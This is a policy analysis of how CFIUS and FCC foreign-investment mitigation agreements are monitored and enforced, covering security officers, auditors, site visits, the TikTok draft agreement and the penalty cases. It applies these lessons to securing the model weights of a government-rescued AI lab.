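Officials have published very little about how often access terms fail or why. CFIUS's monitoring agencies made 40 site visits in 2025, which included checks of physical and computer access controls, but the committee does not break down violations by type. It acknowledges that many violations lead to no penalty, so they may never become public. Manual screening is the only common explanation for failure that is backed by an official finding, in the Marlink order.

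That order does not give the exact cause of the screening failure. A likely problem in any large company is that the personnel department knows an employee's nationality while the IT department creates the accounts. If staff pass that information on by hand, one missed email can cause a breach. The settlement's requirement to check every new employee fits this explanation.

Checking new employees would miss people who already have access. Employees often keep accounts from a previous job in the same company, and some accounts are older than the agreement. The FCC did not report when the 186 employees received their access, so outsiders cannot tell how many of those accounts existed when Marlink signed. The wording quoted in the order covers people to whom the company "intends to allow" access, which fits future employees better than those who have had access for years. The settlement's minimum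 procedures have a similar gap, since they require a check when someone joins but do not expressly require one when an employee moves to a new job within the company.

The Marcatel letter handles inherited access better. Its screening rule covers existing staff as well as new ones, and the company had 30 days from getting its licence to disclose any customer records it already held abroad. An agreement with a lab could go further by cancelling every existing permission on the day it took effect and requiring each person to qualify again. This would disrupt the lab for a few weeks, but it would give the government a complete initial list of who has access.

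Vague wording is a plausible cause of breaches, though neither CFIUS nor the FCC has publicly blamed one on it. One paragraph of the Marcatel letter, for example, gives the company 48 hours to report a security incident, and another gives it 72 hours to send written notice of the same incident. A manager who remembered only the longer deadline could report late and break the agreement by mistake.

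Software could prevent many of the manual errors. The system that creates accounts could block a foreign employee's account until it held a record of the notice and the waiting period had passed. If its nationality records were accurate, such a system would probably have stopped most of Marlink's violations, and it would have automatically produced a log for auditors. However, its administrators could override it, so an agreement that relies on software should require them to be screened before anyone else.

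## Security officers, outside monitors and audits

An access log is useful only if somebody reads it and will report what it shows. Under a mitigation agreement, that job falls to the company's employees, to outside firms it hires, and finally to federal officials. The fullest public description of how they work together is *Foreign Investment in the U.S.* (2024), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. GAO staff read 19 CFIUS agreements, of which 17 required the company to hire compliance staff, 16 let officials enter and inspect, 11 required specific policies or procedures, and 8 required an outside auditor or monitor. The 19 were illustrations, so these counts don't show how common each term is across all agreements.

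### Inside the company

The security officer manages compliance day to day. The company nominates a candidate, and the monitoring agencies interview and approve the candidate before the appointment. One agreement gave the company 14 days to nominate someone, who had to be a US resident, hold only US citizenship and be eligible for a Secret-level clearance. Two weeks is a short time to find such a person who also understands the business, so a company that expects to sign should probably start looking during the negotiations.

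Some agreements add a security director, who sits on the board and checks that the board's strategic decisions comply with the agreement. The security officer might notice that a foreign engineer has an active account, while the director would hear about a plan to move the company's servers into the parent's data centre. A board observer can attend board meetings but cannot vote.

CFIUS expects all of these people to stay in frequent contact with the monitoring agencies and to meet them without anyone else from the company present. They must act in what they reasonably believe is the U.S. national security interest. They must not advise the company on anything that could conflict with their duties, and must promptly tell the agencies if another position they hold in the company creates a conflict. The private meetings are probably the most useful requirement, because an officer can describe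 a problem without a manager in the room.

CFIUS's expectation on conflicts of interest, as worded, might not apply to a security officer who holds no other position in the company, even if the officer's pay creates an obvious conflict. For example, the officer at a rescued lab might hold stock options that would be worthless unless the next federal payment arrived, and reporting a serious breach could stop that payment. An agreement with a lab could avoid this conflict by barring the officer from holding shares or options and fixing the officer's pay in advance.

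### Monitors and auditors

An auditor checks whether the company complied with the agreement during a defined period. A third-party monitor works with the company continuously and reports to the agencies as it goes. One agreement in the GAO sample required an initial audit and let the agencies demand another every year. Another required the company to replace certain software, with a monitor reviewing the replacement on site.

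| Role | Who chooses | Who pays | Reports to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Security officer | Company nominates, agencies approve | Company | Management and the agencies |
| Security director or board observer | Company nominates, agencies approve | Company | The board and the agencies |
| Third-party monitor | Company nominates, agencies can reject | Company | The agencies, continuously |
| Third-party auditor | Company nominates, agencies can reject | Company | The agencies, after each audit |
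| Monitoring agency | Treasury designates | Taxpayers | The full committee |

CFIUS publishes no general rule on who can remove security officers and monitors. A company can ordinarily dismiss an employee or let a contract lapse, so whether it needs the government's consent depends on the individual agreement. Control over removal is at least as important as control over appointment, because a government interview before appointment gives little protection if the company can later dismiss the officer for being difficult. An agreement with a lab should therefore require the agencies' non-objection before the lab dismisses its security officer, cuts the officer's pay or replaces the monitor, and should let the agencies demand that either be replaced.

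### What defence contractors do about a foreign owner

The Defense Department faces a similar problem with foreign-owned American contractors. A contractor needs a company-wide security clearance to do classified work, and one under foreign control can get that clearance only if it limits the owner's influence. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which supervises these companies, uses two main arrangements when the foreign owner has control.

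Under a special security agreement, the owner can still put its own representatives on the board. Outside directors, who are US citizens approved by the department and have no previous ties to the owner, must outnumber them. The outside directors and the cleared company officers on the board form a committee that oversees classified work. BAE Systems, Inc., the American subsidiary of a British arms company, works under such an agreement. Because the owner keeps some influence, the company must meet extra requirements before it can handle the most sensitive categories of information, though some allied owners are exempt.

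A proxy agreement goes further. The owner still receives the profits but gives its voting rights to proxy holders, American citizens with clearances whom the department approves, and they run the company much as if they owned it. CFIUS has borrowed this idea for some of its agreements, in which a proxy holder or voting trustee represents a foreign investor that must stay passive.

Under these arrangements, people with a duty to the government take part in the company's decisions, which a security officer several levels below the chief executive cannot do. A lab could adopt the outside directors and their committee almost unchanged, even if all its shareholders were American.

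A defence proxy agreement would need more rewriting. It normally leaves a few decisions to the owner, including whether to sell the company, sell its main assets or file for bankruptcy. That is reasonable for a healthy contractor, because a new foreign owner would face a fresh review. At a failing lab, those decisions are the most likely to give a foreign buyer the model weights, so the proxy holders or the government would need a veto over them.

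The department can suspend the clearance of a company that breaks its agreement, so, unlike CFIUS after it clears a deal, it keeps its leverage for as long as the company wants classified work.

### From compliance plan to site visit

When GAO asked the agencies about the compliance plans that section 721 requires, they had different ideas of what a plan was. The Energy Department wrote a detailed plan for each agreement, including due dates for the company's documents. Treasury and the Defense Department used tracking lists. Homeland Security wrote no separate plans because it considered the agreements and its existing guidance sufficient, and Justice Department officials understood that Treasury kept the plans for all the agencies.

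CFIUS told Congress that all 36 agreements from 2023 filings had plans, according to WTTL's *CFIUS Annual Report Released*. Both accounts can be true if CFIUS counts an entry on a tracking list as a plan, but a company could learn little from such an entry about what officials would check.

A fuller plan for the invented data-centre company, whose new foreign owner must stay away from AI developers' weights, might run like this:

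1. In the first week, Treasury and the Justice Department hold a meeting with the company to explain the terms, and the plan names Justice as the main contact.
2. Within 14 days, the company nominates a security officer, whom the agencies then interview.
3. By the third month, the company submits its access policy and network diagrams. The agencies ask for changes, and the company trains its staff on the final version.
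4. In the sixth month, an auditor compares every live account with the list of approved people.
5. In the ninth month, officials visit, and the plan sets the date of the next visit according to what they find.
6. If the company misses a deadline or refuses a document, the plan says who contacts it, how long it has to respond, and when the matter goes to the committee.

Most of the work comes at the beginning. Agency officials said violations are also most common then, while the company is still writing its procedures. They usually described these violations as minor. The early rush can permanently weaken an agreement, because many agreements give officials a fixed period to review the company's proposals. If officials miss the deadline, they may lose the chance to object.

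Officials choose companies for site visits by the type of risk, the complexity of the agreement and the company's record. They arrange the agenda with the company beforehand, and visits can be in person or online. Technical experts, such as Navy engineers, Army chemists or Energy Department physicists, often take part. The team inspects facilities, records and computer systems, and checks who has access to the facilities and accounts. It interviews executives, the security officer and a selection of ordinary employees, and follows up on any problem from the last visit. Afterwards the officials write up their findings and can require changes, as they did when they told one company to update a policy and its training.

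The company knows an audit's date and agenda in advance, so it can tidy up. Interviews with ordinary staff reduce that advantage if the questions are practical. Asking an engineer to log in and show which files she can open produces better evidence than asking whether she follows the access policy, since she is likely to say yes. Old logs are also harder to clean up than a server room, if the agreement required the company to keep them where its own administrators could not edit them.

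### How often anyone visits

The numbers for the past three years come from CFIUS's annual reports, some as reported in Export Compliance Daily's *CFIUS Carried Out More Site Visits in FY24* (2025) and Thompson Hine's *Treasury Releases Annual CFIUS Report* (2025). The last column is calculated by division.

| Year | Agreements and conditions monitored at year end | Site visits | Agreements per visit |
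| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 246 | 43 | 5.7 |
| 2024 | 242 | 79 | 3.1 |
| 2025 | 234 | 40 | 5.9 |

If officials had spread their visits evenly, they would have reached each company about once every six years at the 2025 pace and once every three years at the 2024 pace. But they visit some companies several times a year and others not at all. An agreement to keep making a part for the Navy may need little more than confirmation that the factory still makes it.

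MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, attributed the fall to the Trump administration scaling back its predecessor's expansion of oversight. It also calculated that CFIUS averaged 39 visits a year excluding the 2024 peak, so 2024 was the unusual year. The government shutdowns probably also reduced the 2025 total, since CFIUS reported considerable staffing shortages during them. The published figures don't show how much of the fall came from a change of policy and how much from short staffing.

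Colin Costello, a lawyer who represented the intelligence agencies at CFIUS from 2016 to 2020, told MLex that companies report most violations themselves. Marlink's case, for example, began with the company's own notice. The high share of self-reports could mean that visits matter less than they seem to, because the system relies on disclosure. It could equally mean that officials make so few visits that they mostly learn of the breaches companies choose to disclose.

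### Whether the agencies have enough people

The GAO review ran from September 2022 to January 2024. Its staff picked the five agencies that managed the most agreements (Treasury, Defense, Energy, Homeland Security and Justice), read their internal guidance and interviewed their officials. They also collected staffing estimates for 2013 to 2022 and compared the agencies' practices with federal standards for management and cooperation.

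The number of active agreements grew from about five at the end of 2000 to almost 230 at the end of 2022, roughly quadrupling in the last ten of those years. Staffing also grew, but officials at three of the five agencies said it was still insufficient. The Defense Department wanted each case officer to handle no more than 15 agreements, but they were handling about 27, which leaves roughly nine working days a year for each company, before training and paperwork. Treasury thought visits should generally happen at least once a year, but for many agreements it visited only about every three years. The Energy Department sometimes declined to lead on agreements in its own field because it lacked the staff, and left them to an agency with similar interests and more people.

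Most of this evidence comes from officials describing their own workloads, and officials who want a larger budget have a reason to call themselves overstretched. Treasury classed the staff numbers as sensitive and left them out of the public version, so outsiders cannot check the ratios. The site-visit totals do support the officials' account, since even the record 79 visits in 2024 would have covered less than a third of the agreements if each had gone to a different company.

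Treasury accepted all five recommendations, and GAO has since marked three as implemented:

| Recommendation | Status | What Treasury reported |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Write down how the committee decides on enforcement | Open | Draft procedures out for comment, April 2025 |
| Write down how it reviews old agreements | Implemented | Procedures agreed by February 2025, with a review for possible termination every two years |
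| Document the purpose of hiring more monitoring staff | Implemented | A July 2024 memo with a target caseload for each person |
| Analyse whether the new staffing is enough | Open | Treasury still reassessing, April 2025 |
| Hold regular talks between agencies on staffing | Implemented | Twice-yearly meetings from June 2025 |

The finished items are a memo, a set of procedures and a series of meetings. Treasury had not yet shown whether it has enough staff, which is the harder part. Its whole CFIUS programme, which includes monitoring, grew from 88 full-time posts in fiscal 2023 to 122 in fiscal 2024, according to MLex. Yet visits halved in 2025, so more posts do not guarantee more inspections.

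Defense officials said that agreements on data and information security take more work to monitor than agreements on supply, and an AI lab's agreement would be among the harder ones. Nine days a year might be enough for officials to read the lab's reports, but not to independently check systems that change every week. Rescuers could solve this more easily than CFIUS can, by setting aside part of the rescue money for a permanent monitoring team before the lab receives the rest.

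### Does a monitor go easy on the company that pays it?

Agencies that are short of staff rely on outside monitors. Treasury told GAO that it hoped its new staff would reduce that reliance, while Defense officials thought the whole committee should decide how much to use monitors. The company being monitored nominates the monitor, signs the contract and pays the bills, so a monitor that wants to keep the contract or win the next one has a reason to be lenient. It can, without lying, describe a missed deadline as a misunderstanding, or test ten accounts where a stricter firm would test all of them.

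Monitoring firms acknowledge that they serve two sides. *Successful CFIUS Monitorships*, by Cook, Banerji and Klemencic of the consulting firm Ankura, calls the monitor an "honest broker" that needs the government's confidence and the company's trust. It says the monitor should be as energetic as the agencies would be if they did the work themselves, and should spare the company "unnecessary friction". Those aims conflict when the monitor finds a problem that is expensive to fix. The paper also comes from a firm that sells monitoring services.

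The best evidence on how hiring and oversight affect auditors comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. Esther Duflo and colleagues ran an experiment, published in 2013, that gave some factories randomly chosen auditors, paid those auditors from a central fund, and had inspectors recheck some of their readings. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it does not show that payment alone made the difference, and measuring smoke is easier than judging a computer network. But it suggests that auditors respond to who hires them and to the chance that somebody will check their work.

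CFIUS already has some protection against this. The agencies can reject a nominee and comment on the audit plan, and the 2025 terms include rules to prevent or disclose conflicts of interest. A monitor that loses the agencies' trust also loses future work, since they can reject it for other agreements. But these measures work better against a plainly unsuitable monitor than against a competent firm that is slightly too reluctant to criticize, because officials who rarely visit have little to compare its reports with.

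In a rescue, much of the lab's money would come from the government, so the monitoring agencies could choose the outside monitor themselves and deduct its fee from each payment to the lab. They could also recheck a sample of its findings, as in Gujarat. This would remove the lab's influence over the monitor but could introduce the government's. If the rescue gave the government shares, the officials managing them would, like the lab, prefer favorable reports, so the agency that chooses the monitor should not be the one that holds the shares.

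### TikTok's draft agreement

The most ambitious supervision plan proposed under CFIUS was for TikTok, whose parent company, ByteDance, is based in China. The government rejected the plan. The Supreme Court's *Joint Appendix* (2024), a collection of papers from the lawsuit that followed, contains a redacted copy of the roughly 100-page draft agreement and the appeals court's opinion.

The case began with ByteDance's purchase of Musical.ly, another video app. ByteDance then relaunched TikTok in the United States in 2018, and CFIUS sent it questions the following year. In August 2020 the committee concluded that TikTok could not sufficiently reduce the risks and referred the deal to the President, who ordered ByteDance to divest. ByteDance challenged the order in court, and the two sides resumed negotiations. The draft in the court papers is dated 23 August 2022.

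The plan centred on a separate American subsidiary, TikTok U.S. Data Security, which would control American users' data. In a handout now on the Maryland legislature's website, TikTok said that the subsidiary's board would answer to CFIUS and that CFIUS would approve its officers. Neither the board nor the officers would report to TikTok's or ByteDance's leaders. Oracle, an American cloud company, would run the service on its own servers. Oracle and a separate source code inspector would examine all software before it entered the system, and unapproved code could not run. In a later version of the handout, TikTok added that Oracle would compile the source code into the finished app and send it to the app stores. That would prevent ByteDance from showing inspectors one program and releasing another.

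Forbes obtained a draft of the TikTok agreement, and other outlets reported its contents. The draft would require a third-party monitor, a third-party auditor, a cybersecurity auditor and the code inspector, according to *U.S. Emulates Communist China in New TikTok Draft Agreement*, a critical piece in the libertarian magazine Reason. The Justice and Defense Departments could examine TikTok's American premises and servers with little or no notice, according to ETCentric's *Plans for TikTok Containment Would Give Feds Broad Power*. They could also veto the subsidiary's senior hires, block changes to its moderation and privacy policies and, in some circumstances, make ByteDance suspend the service.

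Ama Adams, a CFIUS lawyer at Ropes & Gray (2023), considered the inspections and the monitor fairly typical, but she had not seen a structure with "allegiance to the United States" to that extent. She was apparently referring to a security committee whose members would put national security first and keep their work from ByteDance. CFIUS already asks individual security officers to act in the national interest. The draft would have extended that duty to a group with real power over the business.

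TikTok built much of this without a signed agreement and said it had spent more than $2 billion on it. According to TikTok, as reported in Arab News' *TikTok accuses federal agency of ‘political demagoguery’ in legal challenge*, a senior Treasury official told the company in March 2023 that the draft was insufficient and that a solution would require ByteDance to sell the app and the source code to leave China. In April 2024 Congress passed a law that would ban the app from 19 January 2025 unless ByteDance sold it.

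In court, the government said that some data about Americans would still reach China under the draft agreement, and that ByteDance would keep some influence over the American service. Officials did not trust ByteDance to comply in good faith, and did not think they had the visibility or staff to catch violations. The government said TikTok's source code had about two billion lines and that Oracle had estimated a review would take three years. That is about 1.8 million lines a day, so software would have to do nearly all the reading, while ByteDance's engineers kept changing the code.

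The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the law on 6 December 2024. It considered the draft agreement as a less drastic alternative to a forced sale, but accepted the government's judgement that the agreement was inadequate. The Supreme Court upheld the law on 17 January 2025 and held that the government did not have to choose the least restrictive solution. Both courts deferred considerably to officials on national security. Their rulings therefore show that the government's doubts were reasonable enough to act on, but not whether the inspections would have worked.

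President Trump then postponed enforcement several times. In January 2026 a new joint venture took over the American service's data protection, content moderation and recommendation system. Oracle, the American investment firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investor MGX each took 15 percent, and ByteDance kept 19.9 percent, just under the law's limit of 20 percent. Oracle still hosts the American data and checks the software. The venture promised to retrain the recommendation system on American users' data, while ByteDance's side kept the advertising and shopping businesses. The settlement kept much of the technical supervision but changed the ownership, so officials did not have to trust ByteDance as much.

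The case also shows the limits of inspecting software. By compiling the app itself, Oracle could establish that the program on people's phones came from the code it had received. That check is valuable, but it does not show that anyone understood the code. Even a perfect reading of the code would not fully explain what a recommendation system does, because its choices also depend on patterns it has learned from users' behaviour. To find out whether it favours a foreign government's views, inspectors would have to test its recommendations repeatedly as it learns.

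A promise about how an AI model will behave would run into the same difficulty, but a promise about who can copy its weights is easier to check, because inspectors can concentrate on where the file is stored and the routes by which it could leave. That advantage disappears if the lab keeps the weights on the same network as all its other software, since any program there might be used to copy them out. Before inspections began, the lab would have to move the weights to a small, separate system that runs few programs.

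The government would also trust a rescued lab more at first than it trusted ByteDance, since the lab's managers would presumably not answer to a hostile state. The managers might still have a financial reason to hide a foreign sale, so officials would need some evidence that the managers did not handle, such as logs sent straight to the monitor.

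## What happens when a company breaks its agreement

Suppose the invented data-centre company's logs show that three of its new parent's engineers have had working accounts on the AI developers' servers since the deal closed. The company has broken its agreement, and the consequences depend largely on whether it tells the government, whether anyone used the accounts, and how quickly it closes them.

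### From disclosure to payment

Agreements often require the company to report actual or suspected violations, so the security officer should write to the monitoring agencies. If nobody does, officials may hear from the third-party monitor, find the accounts on a site visit, or get a tip from the public. CFIUS has a dedicated email address for such tips.

The agencies then investigate. Under a rule Treasury published in the Federal Register (2024), CFIUS can fine the company up to $5 million for a material misstatement in its answers, provided officials asked in writing, set a deadline and warned of the penalty. CFIUS can also subpoena outsiders, such as banks and service providers.

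Meanwhile the company closes the accounts. The agencies may negotiate a remediation plan with it, perhaps requiring new passwords and an outside review of the old logs. If the company breaks the plan, it can face further penalties.

The committee may respond to a violation with only a letter recording it. Otherwise it sends a notice of penalty, and the company has 20 business days to petition for reconsideration and defend or explain its conduct. The committee then has 20 business days to make a final decision. If nobody extends either period, the process takes about eight weeks.

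A company can contest a proposed fine by petitioning CFIUS, the same committee that proposed it. The two sides can settle at any point before the final decision. CFIUS says it "resolved" seven of its nine published cases and "imposed" a penalty in the other two, so settlements are probably common. A judge becomes involved only if the company sues, or if it refuses to pay and the government sues for the money in federal district court, as the regulations allow.

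### How high a fine can go

Section 800.901 of title 31 of the Code of Federal Regulations sets the maximum penalty for breaking a CFIUS agreement. The maximum depends on when the company signed, and the penalty applies only if the company violated a material provision.

| Agreement signed | Fault required | Maximum for each violation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before 11 October 2018 | Intent or gross negligence | $250,000 or the value of the deal, whichever is greater |
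| 11 October 2018 to 25 December 2024 | None | The same |
| From 26 December 2024 | None | The greatest of $5 million, the value of the deal, the violator's stake in the business when the deal took place, and its stake at the time of the violation |

Treasury said it raised the $250,000 figure because it was more than 15 years old and because some deals were too small for their value to be an adequate cap. The new $5 million figure makes no difference to a $2 billion acquisition, because the old rule already allowed a fine of up to $2 billion.

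The last measure in the table could matter more for AI companies. If a foreign fund paid $40 million for a tenth of a start-up in 2026 and broke its agreement in 2029, when the start-up was worth $8 billion, the old formula would cap the fine at $40 million for each violation. The new formula would raise that cap to $800 million, the value of the fund's stake when it broke the agreement. If the start-up had collapsed instead, the cap would still be $40 million.

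The formula is less clear when the American business breaks the agreement, because a company does not ordinarily own a stake in itself. The maximum penalty would probably be $5 million or the value of the deal, whichever was greater. A rescued lab would have no purchase price, so its agreement would need to base the cap on something else, such as the total federal money promised. Even a large cap might do little to deter a company that depends on public money.

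The increase doesn't apply to agreements that companies signed before it took effect, which are still the large majority.

### What makes the committee harsh or lenient

Under the Enforcement and Penalty Guidelines it issued in 2022, CFIUS weighs aggravating and mitigating factors case by case rather than calculating penalties by formula. A factor that matters in one case may not matter in another. CFIUS has cited the factors below in penalty cases or in explaining why it sometimes sends only a letter.

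| Subject | Counts against the company | Counts in its favour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harm | Harm to national security, or a serious risk of it | Little potential for harm |
| Fault | Managers were involved | The violation was inadvertent |
| Duration | Long or repeated violations | A first violation of limited scope |
| Response | Failure to disclose, or late notice | Prompt disclosure, repair and cooperation |
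| Capacity | No compliance procedures or training | A strong compliance programme, or a small and inexperienced company |
| Circumstances | No serious effort to comply | Unusually difficult outside conditions |

A leading AI lab could hardly claim to be small or inexperienced, but it might well blame difficult conditions for a breach. In 2023 CFIUS held two companies less responsible for missing a deadline, partly because of market conditions during the COVID pandemic. A lab could argue that it cut its security staff because its lenders had withdrawn. Its agreement should rule out a shortage of money as a mitigating factor, since everyone would know about the shortage when they signed.

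A company that voluntarily reports a breach may get a smaller penalty, but it can still get one, so it has the most reason to report when an auditor will probably find the breach anyway.

CFIUS's "Determination of Noncompliance Transmittal" letters carry no fine. They generally go to companies whose first violation was inadvertent, limited and harmless, but a letter can count against a company that breaks its agreement again. CFIUS has sent them to companies that failed to keep protected information on a separate network, moved assets to a company under foreign control, or failed to prevent unauthorised access to restricted intellectual property.

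Those violations sound much like ones that have cost other companies millions. The outcomes differed because of the circumstances, most of which CFIUS does not publish. With model weights, even a first, inadvertent violation could do all the harm, because a foreign intelligence service needs to copy the file only once. A lab's agreement should therefore require a stronger response than a letter whenever an unauthorised person may have copied the weights.

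### The penalties CFIUS has published

CFIUS lists nine penalties since 2018:

| Year | Penalty | Violation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2018 | $1 million | Repeated breaches, including missing security policies and inadequate reports |
| 2019 | $750,000 | Failure to restrict and monitor access to protected data under an interim order |
| 2023 | $100,000 | Missed deadline for selling the foreign investor's stake |
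| 2023 | $200,000 | Another missed deadline for a sale, with repeated breaches of other terms |
| 2023 | $990,000 | No statement of foreign ownership on the company's website, on two occasions |
| 2024 | $1.25 million | Five material misstatements in a filing, including forged documents and signatures |
| 2024 | $8.5 million | No security director or working security committee after shareholders removed the independent directors |
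| 2024 | $18 million | Failure to move sensitive assets into a protected subsidiary |
| 2024 | $60 million | T-Mobile's failure to prevent unauthorised access to sensitive data and report it promptly |

T-Mobile accounts for about two-thirds of the total. The company, which is majority-owned by Deutsche Telekom, signed its mitigation agreement in 2018 in connection with its merger with Sprint, another mobile carrier. CFIUS found that between August 2020 and June 2021 T-Mobile failed to take appropriate measures against unauthorised access to certain sensitive data. It also failed to report some incidents promptly, which delayed the committee's investigation. CFIUS concluded that the violations had harmed national security.

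T-Mobile gave a milder account, according to Insurance Journal's *T-Mobile Fined $60 Million Over Unauthorized Data Access* (2024). It said that technical problems during its integration with Sprint had affected information from a small number of law enforcement requests, that the data never left the law enforcement community, and that it had reported the problem "in a timely manner". The two sides disagree about the reporting, but both could be partly right about the harm. A request for someone's phone records can reveal that the person is under investigation, so it could do damage even if only the wrong officials saw it.

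TechRadar's *T-Mobile fined $60 million over unauthorized data access* puts the value of the Sprint deal at $23 billion, which makes the fine about 0.26 percent of it. The regulation would have allowed a fine of up to the deal's full value for each violation. The cap therefore did not limit the fine in the largest case so far, and a higher cap would not have made the committee more willing to impose a larger fine.

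CFIUS sent T-Mobile its first notice of penalty in 2023, about two years after the violations ended, and the case closed in 2024. The public learned of the fine that August. BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported that naming the company broke with the committee's past practice. CFIUS says it may disclose more when a company has already made its agreement public, as T-Mobile had.

The $8.5 million case is closer to what could go wrong at a lab. The company's majority shareholders arranged to remove all its independent directors, which left nobody to do the compliance work the agreement assigned to the security director and the board's security committee. CFIUS still held the company responsible. A non-objection rule for dismissing a lab's security officer would therefore need to cover its independent directors too.

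In the $18 million case, several parties to an acquisition had agreed to put sensitive assets into a protected subsidiary when the deal closed. They didn't, and the foreign buyer could have gained access to the assets. In the settlement, the buyer agreed to sell its interest in the subsidiary, and CFIUS could waive part of the fine if the parties completed the sale and other corrective steps. This gave them a financial reason to finish the work.

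The $1.25 million penalty was the maximum under the old rules, $250,000 for each of five misstatements. The same filing today could cost $25 million. The 2023 fines are harder to explain by risk alone. One company paid $990,000 for leaving a notice off its website, while two others paid $100,000 and $200,000 for failing to remove a foreign investor by the deadline. The first company's managers were involved in its violations, and it did not disclose them itself. The pandemic counted in favor of the other two, as did the small size of one of them. Deal values may also have limited the smaller fines, but CFIUS does not publish those values.

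### Remedies other than fines

An agreement can set in advance the amount a company must pay for a breach, known as liquidated damages. Under the CFIUS regulations, this amount must be a reasonable assessment of the harm to national security that a breach could cause, and the committee must consider how severe the actual breach was before it demands the full sum. These damages are separate from any penalty.

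Liquidated damages would suit an agreement protecting model weights because nobody could calculate the loss after a secret theft, and the government would need to prove only the breach. However, CFIUS doesn't mention them in its public list of remedies or in any of the nine cases, so there is no public record of how well they work.

The committee can also withdraw the company's safe harbor and review the deal again. Section 721 allows this for a breach only if the lead agency certifies that the breach is material and the committee finds that no other remedy is adequate. A new review could lead to stricter terms or a presidential order to sell, but if the rescue had no foreign buyer, the committee would have no earlier review to reopen.

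The committee also forces sales in a milder way, by writing a divestment deadline into an agreement. The two 2023 cases show that companies can miss such deadlines without seriously trying to sell, and then pay a modest fine. Companies would find a deadline harder to ignore if a trustee could sell the stake once it passed.

CFIUS can also require a company that broke its agreement to submit any covered transactions for review for up to five years. It can ask a court for an injunction, which is an order to do something or stop doing it. An injunction could prevent a lab from sending its weights abroad, which is better than any fine afterwards, but only if officials learn of the plan in time.

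The heaviest sanction for a telecom company is losing its licence. In October 2021 the FCC revoked the authorisations of China Telecom Americas, a subsidiary of a Chinese state-owned carrier, after the Team Telecom agencies recommended it. The FCC found, among other things, that the company had broken two of the five promises in its 2007 letter to the government. Officials were also worried about the Chinese government's influence over the company, so the case doesn't show that a breach alone would cost an ordinary carrier its licence. Marlink, which had no comparable owner, paid $175,000 and kept operating.

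### Whether a company can insist on a jury

The Seventh Amendment to the Constitution preserves the right to a jury in many civil lawsuits, and companies have used it to challenge fines that agencies impose without going to court. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled in *SEC v. Jarkesy* that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) could not impose penalties for securities fraud through its in-house process.

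The mobile carriers AT&T and Verizon then made the same argument against the FCC, which had ordered them to pay about $57 million and $47 million, respectively, for failing to protect customers' location data. Both paid and went to court. In June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against them by eight votes to one in *FCC v. AT&T, Inc* (2026).

The Court reasoned that an FCC fine order does not oblige anyone to pay. The FCC cannot seize a company's assets or charge interest on an unpaid fine, and it cannot hold the unpaid order against the company in later proceedings. To collect, the Justice Department must sue within five years and prove the whole case to a jury, which owes the FCC's findings no deference. The SEC, by contrast, could take its penalties directly from people's wages without a jury ever deciding whether they had broken the law.

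The decision leaves the FCC's power to fine intact but makes its fines easier to resist. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026), an analysis for members of Congress, suggests that more companies may now refuse to pay and wait to see whether the Justice Department sues. If the fine were for breaching a Team Telecom letter, the decision to sue would fall to the department whose head chairs Team Telecom. The department would presumably care about the case, though it might not have lawyers to spare for a $175,000 fine. Refusing to pay would not protect the company's licence, because the FCC could still consider the underlying facts in a later proceeding, where the company could dispute them.

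The Court did not rule on CFIUS, but its reasoning would fit CFIUS penalties if courts treated a suit to collect one as a full jury trial. The CFIUS regulations allow the government to sue but, unlike the FCC's statute, do not guarantee a fresh trial. If a court enforced the committee's decision without one, the process would look more like the SEC's. CFIUS can also count an earlier violation against a company when it sets a later penalty, even if the earlier one ended in a letter. The FCC cannot use an unpaid order this way, which was part of why the Court upheld the FCC's system.

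The government could also invoke the exception to the jury right that the Court recognises for certain "public rights". The Congressional Research Service lists foreign commerce among the traditional examples, and officials could argue that conditions on foreign investment belong in that category. A company could reply that the government is accusing it of breaking a signed agreement, much like in an ordinary contract dispute, which juries have decided for centuries. Neither argument is obviously right, and no published CFIUS case has tested them.

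The foreign-commerce argument would be much weaker for a lab with only American owners. The simplest protection is to write the agreement so that the government must prove a disputed breach in court, as the FCC must. Alternatively, the lab could waive its right to a jury when it signs, although a company about to run out of money might later claim it had no real choice.

### No fines in 2025

CFIUS's annual report for 2025 mentions no fines. Section 721 requires the report to describe any action to impose penalties, so there were probably none. As of 30 July 2026, CFIUS's online list of penalties also had none after 2024. But CFIUS did issue two formal determinations that companies had failed to make mandatory filings. It also says that its monitoring agencies worked with companies to fix breaches of mitigation agreements where they found them, but does not say how many they found.

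CFIUS also lists no fines for 2020, 2021 or 2022, so a year without them is not unusual in itself. The unusual period was 2023 and 2024, which account for seven of the nine penalties. According to the law firm Willkie (2024), Treasury said by August 2024 that it had issued three times as many penalties in those two years as in the committee's whole earlier history.

CFIUS averaged 1.3 penalties a year from 2018 to 2024. If penalties arrived at random at that rate, about 28 percent of years would have none. At the 2023–24 rate of 3.5 a year, only about 3 percent would. The calculation is rough, since penalties depend on staff and priorities and are not really random, but it suggests that 2025 was either an ordinary year or a sharp break with a short-lived enforcement campaign, depending on which period it is compared with.

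The halving of site visits in 2025 is weaker evidence of lighter enforcement than it may seem, because fines can come years after violations. T-Mobile was fined in 2024 for violations that ended in 2021, so fewer visits in 2025 would mostly reduce fines in later years. Penalties in 2025 should instead have reflected the record number of visits in 2024. If those visits found serious violations, CFIUS either decided not to fine the companies or had not finished their cases. The government shutdowns and staff shortages could explain some delay, and the committee says it is still investigating other potential violations.

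The more favourable reading is that companies fixed their problems without needing a fine. CFIUS says that in 2025 it helped companies meet their obligations and taught them better practices. Officials had also told GAO that early violations were usually minor. The publicity around T-Mobile may have frightened other companies into checking their systems and reporting problems sooner. If so, the 2024 fines helped reduce the need for fines in 2025.

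A lack of fines is poor evidence of compliance, particularly when most reports of violations come from the companies themselves. Anyone looking at the record in 2021 would have seen no fines and might have concluded that companies were complying, but T-Mobile was then committing the violations that later led to the largest penalty in the committee's history.

The published record fits a retreat from the 2023–24 level of enforcement better than a sudden improvement in corporate behaviour, but the delay in bringing cases makes that conclusion weak. Treasury could settle much of the question without naming any company by publishing how many violations it found, how many letters it sent and how long repairs took. A rescue agreement could require the same figures for the lab every year, leaving out details that would show a thief which defences had failed.

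## Writing weight security into an agreement

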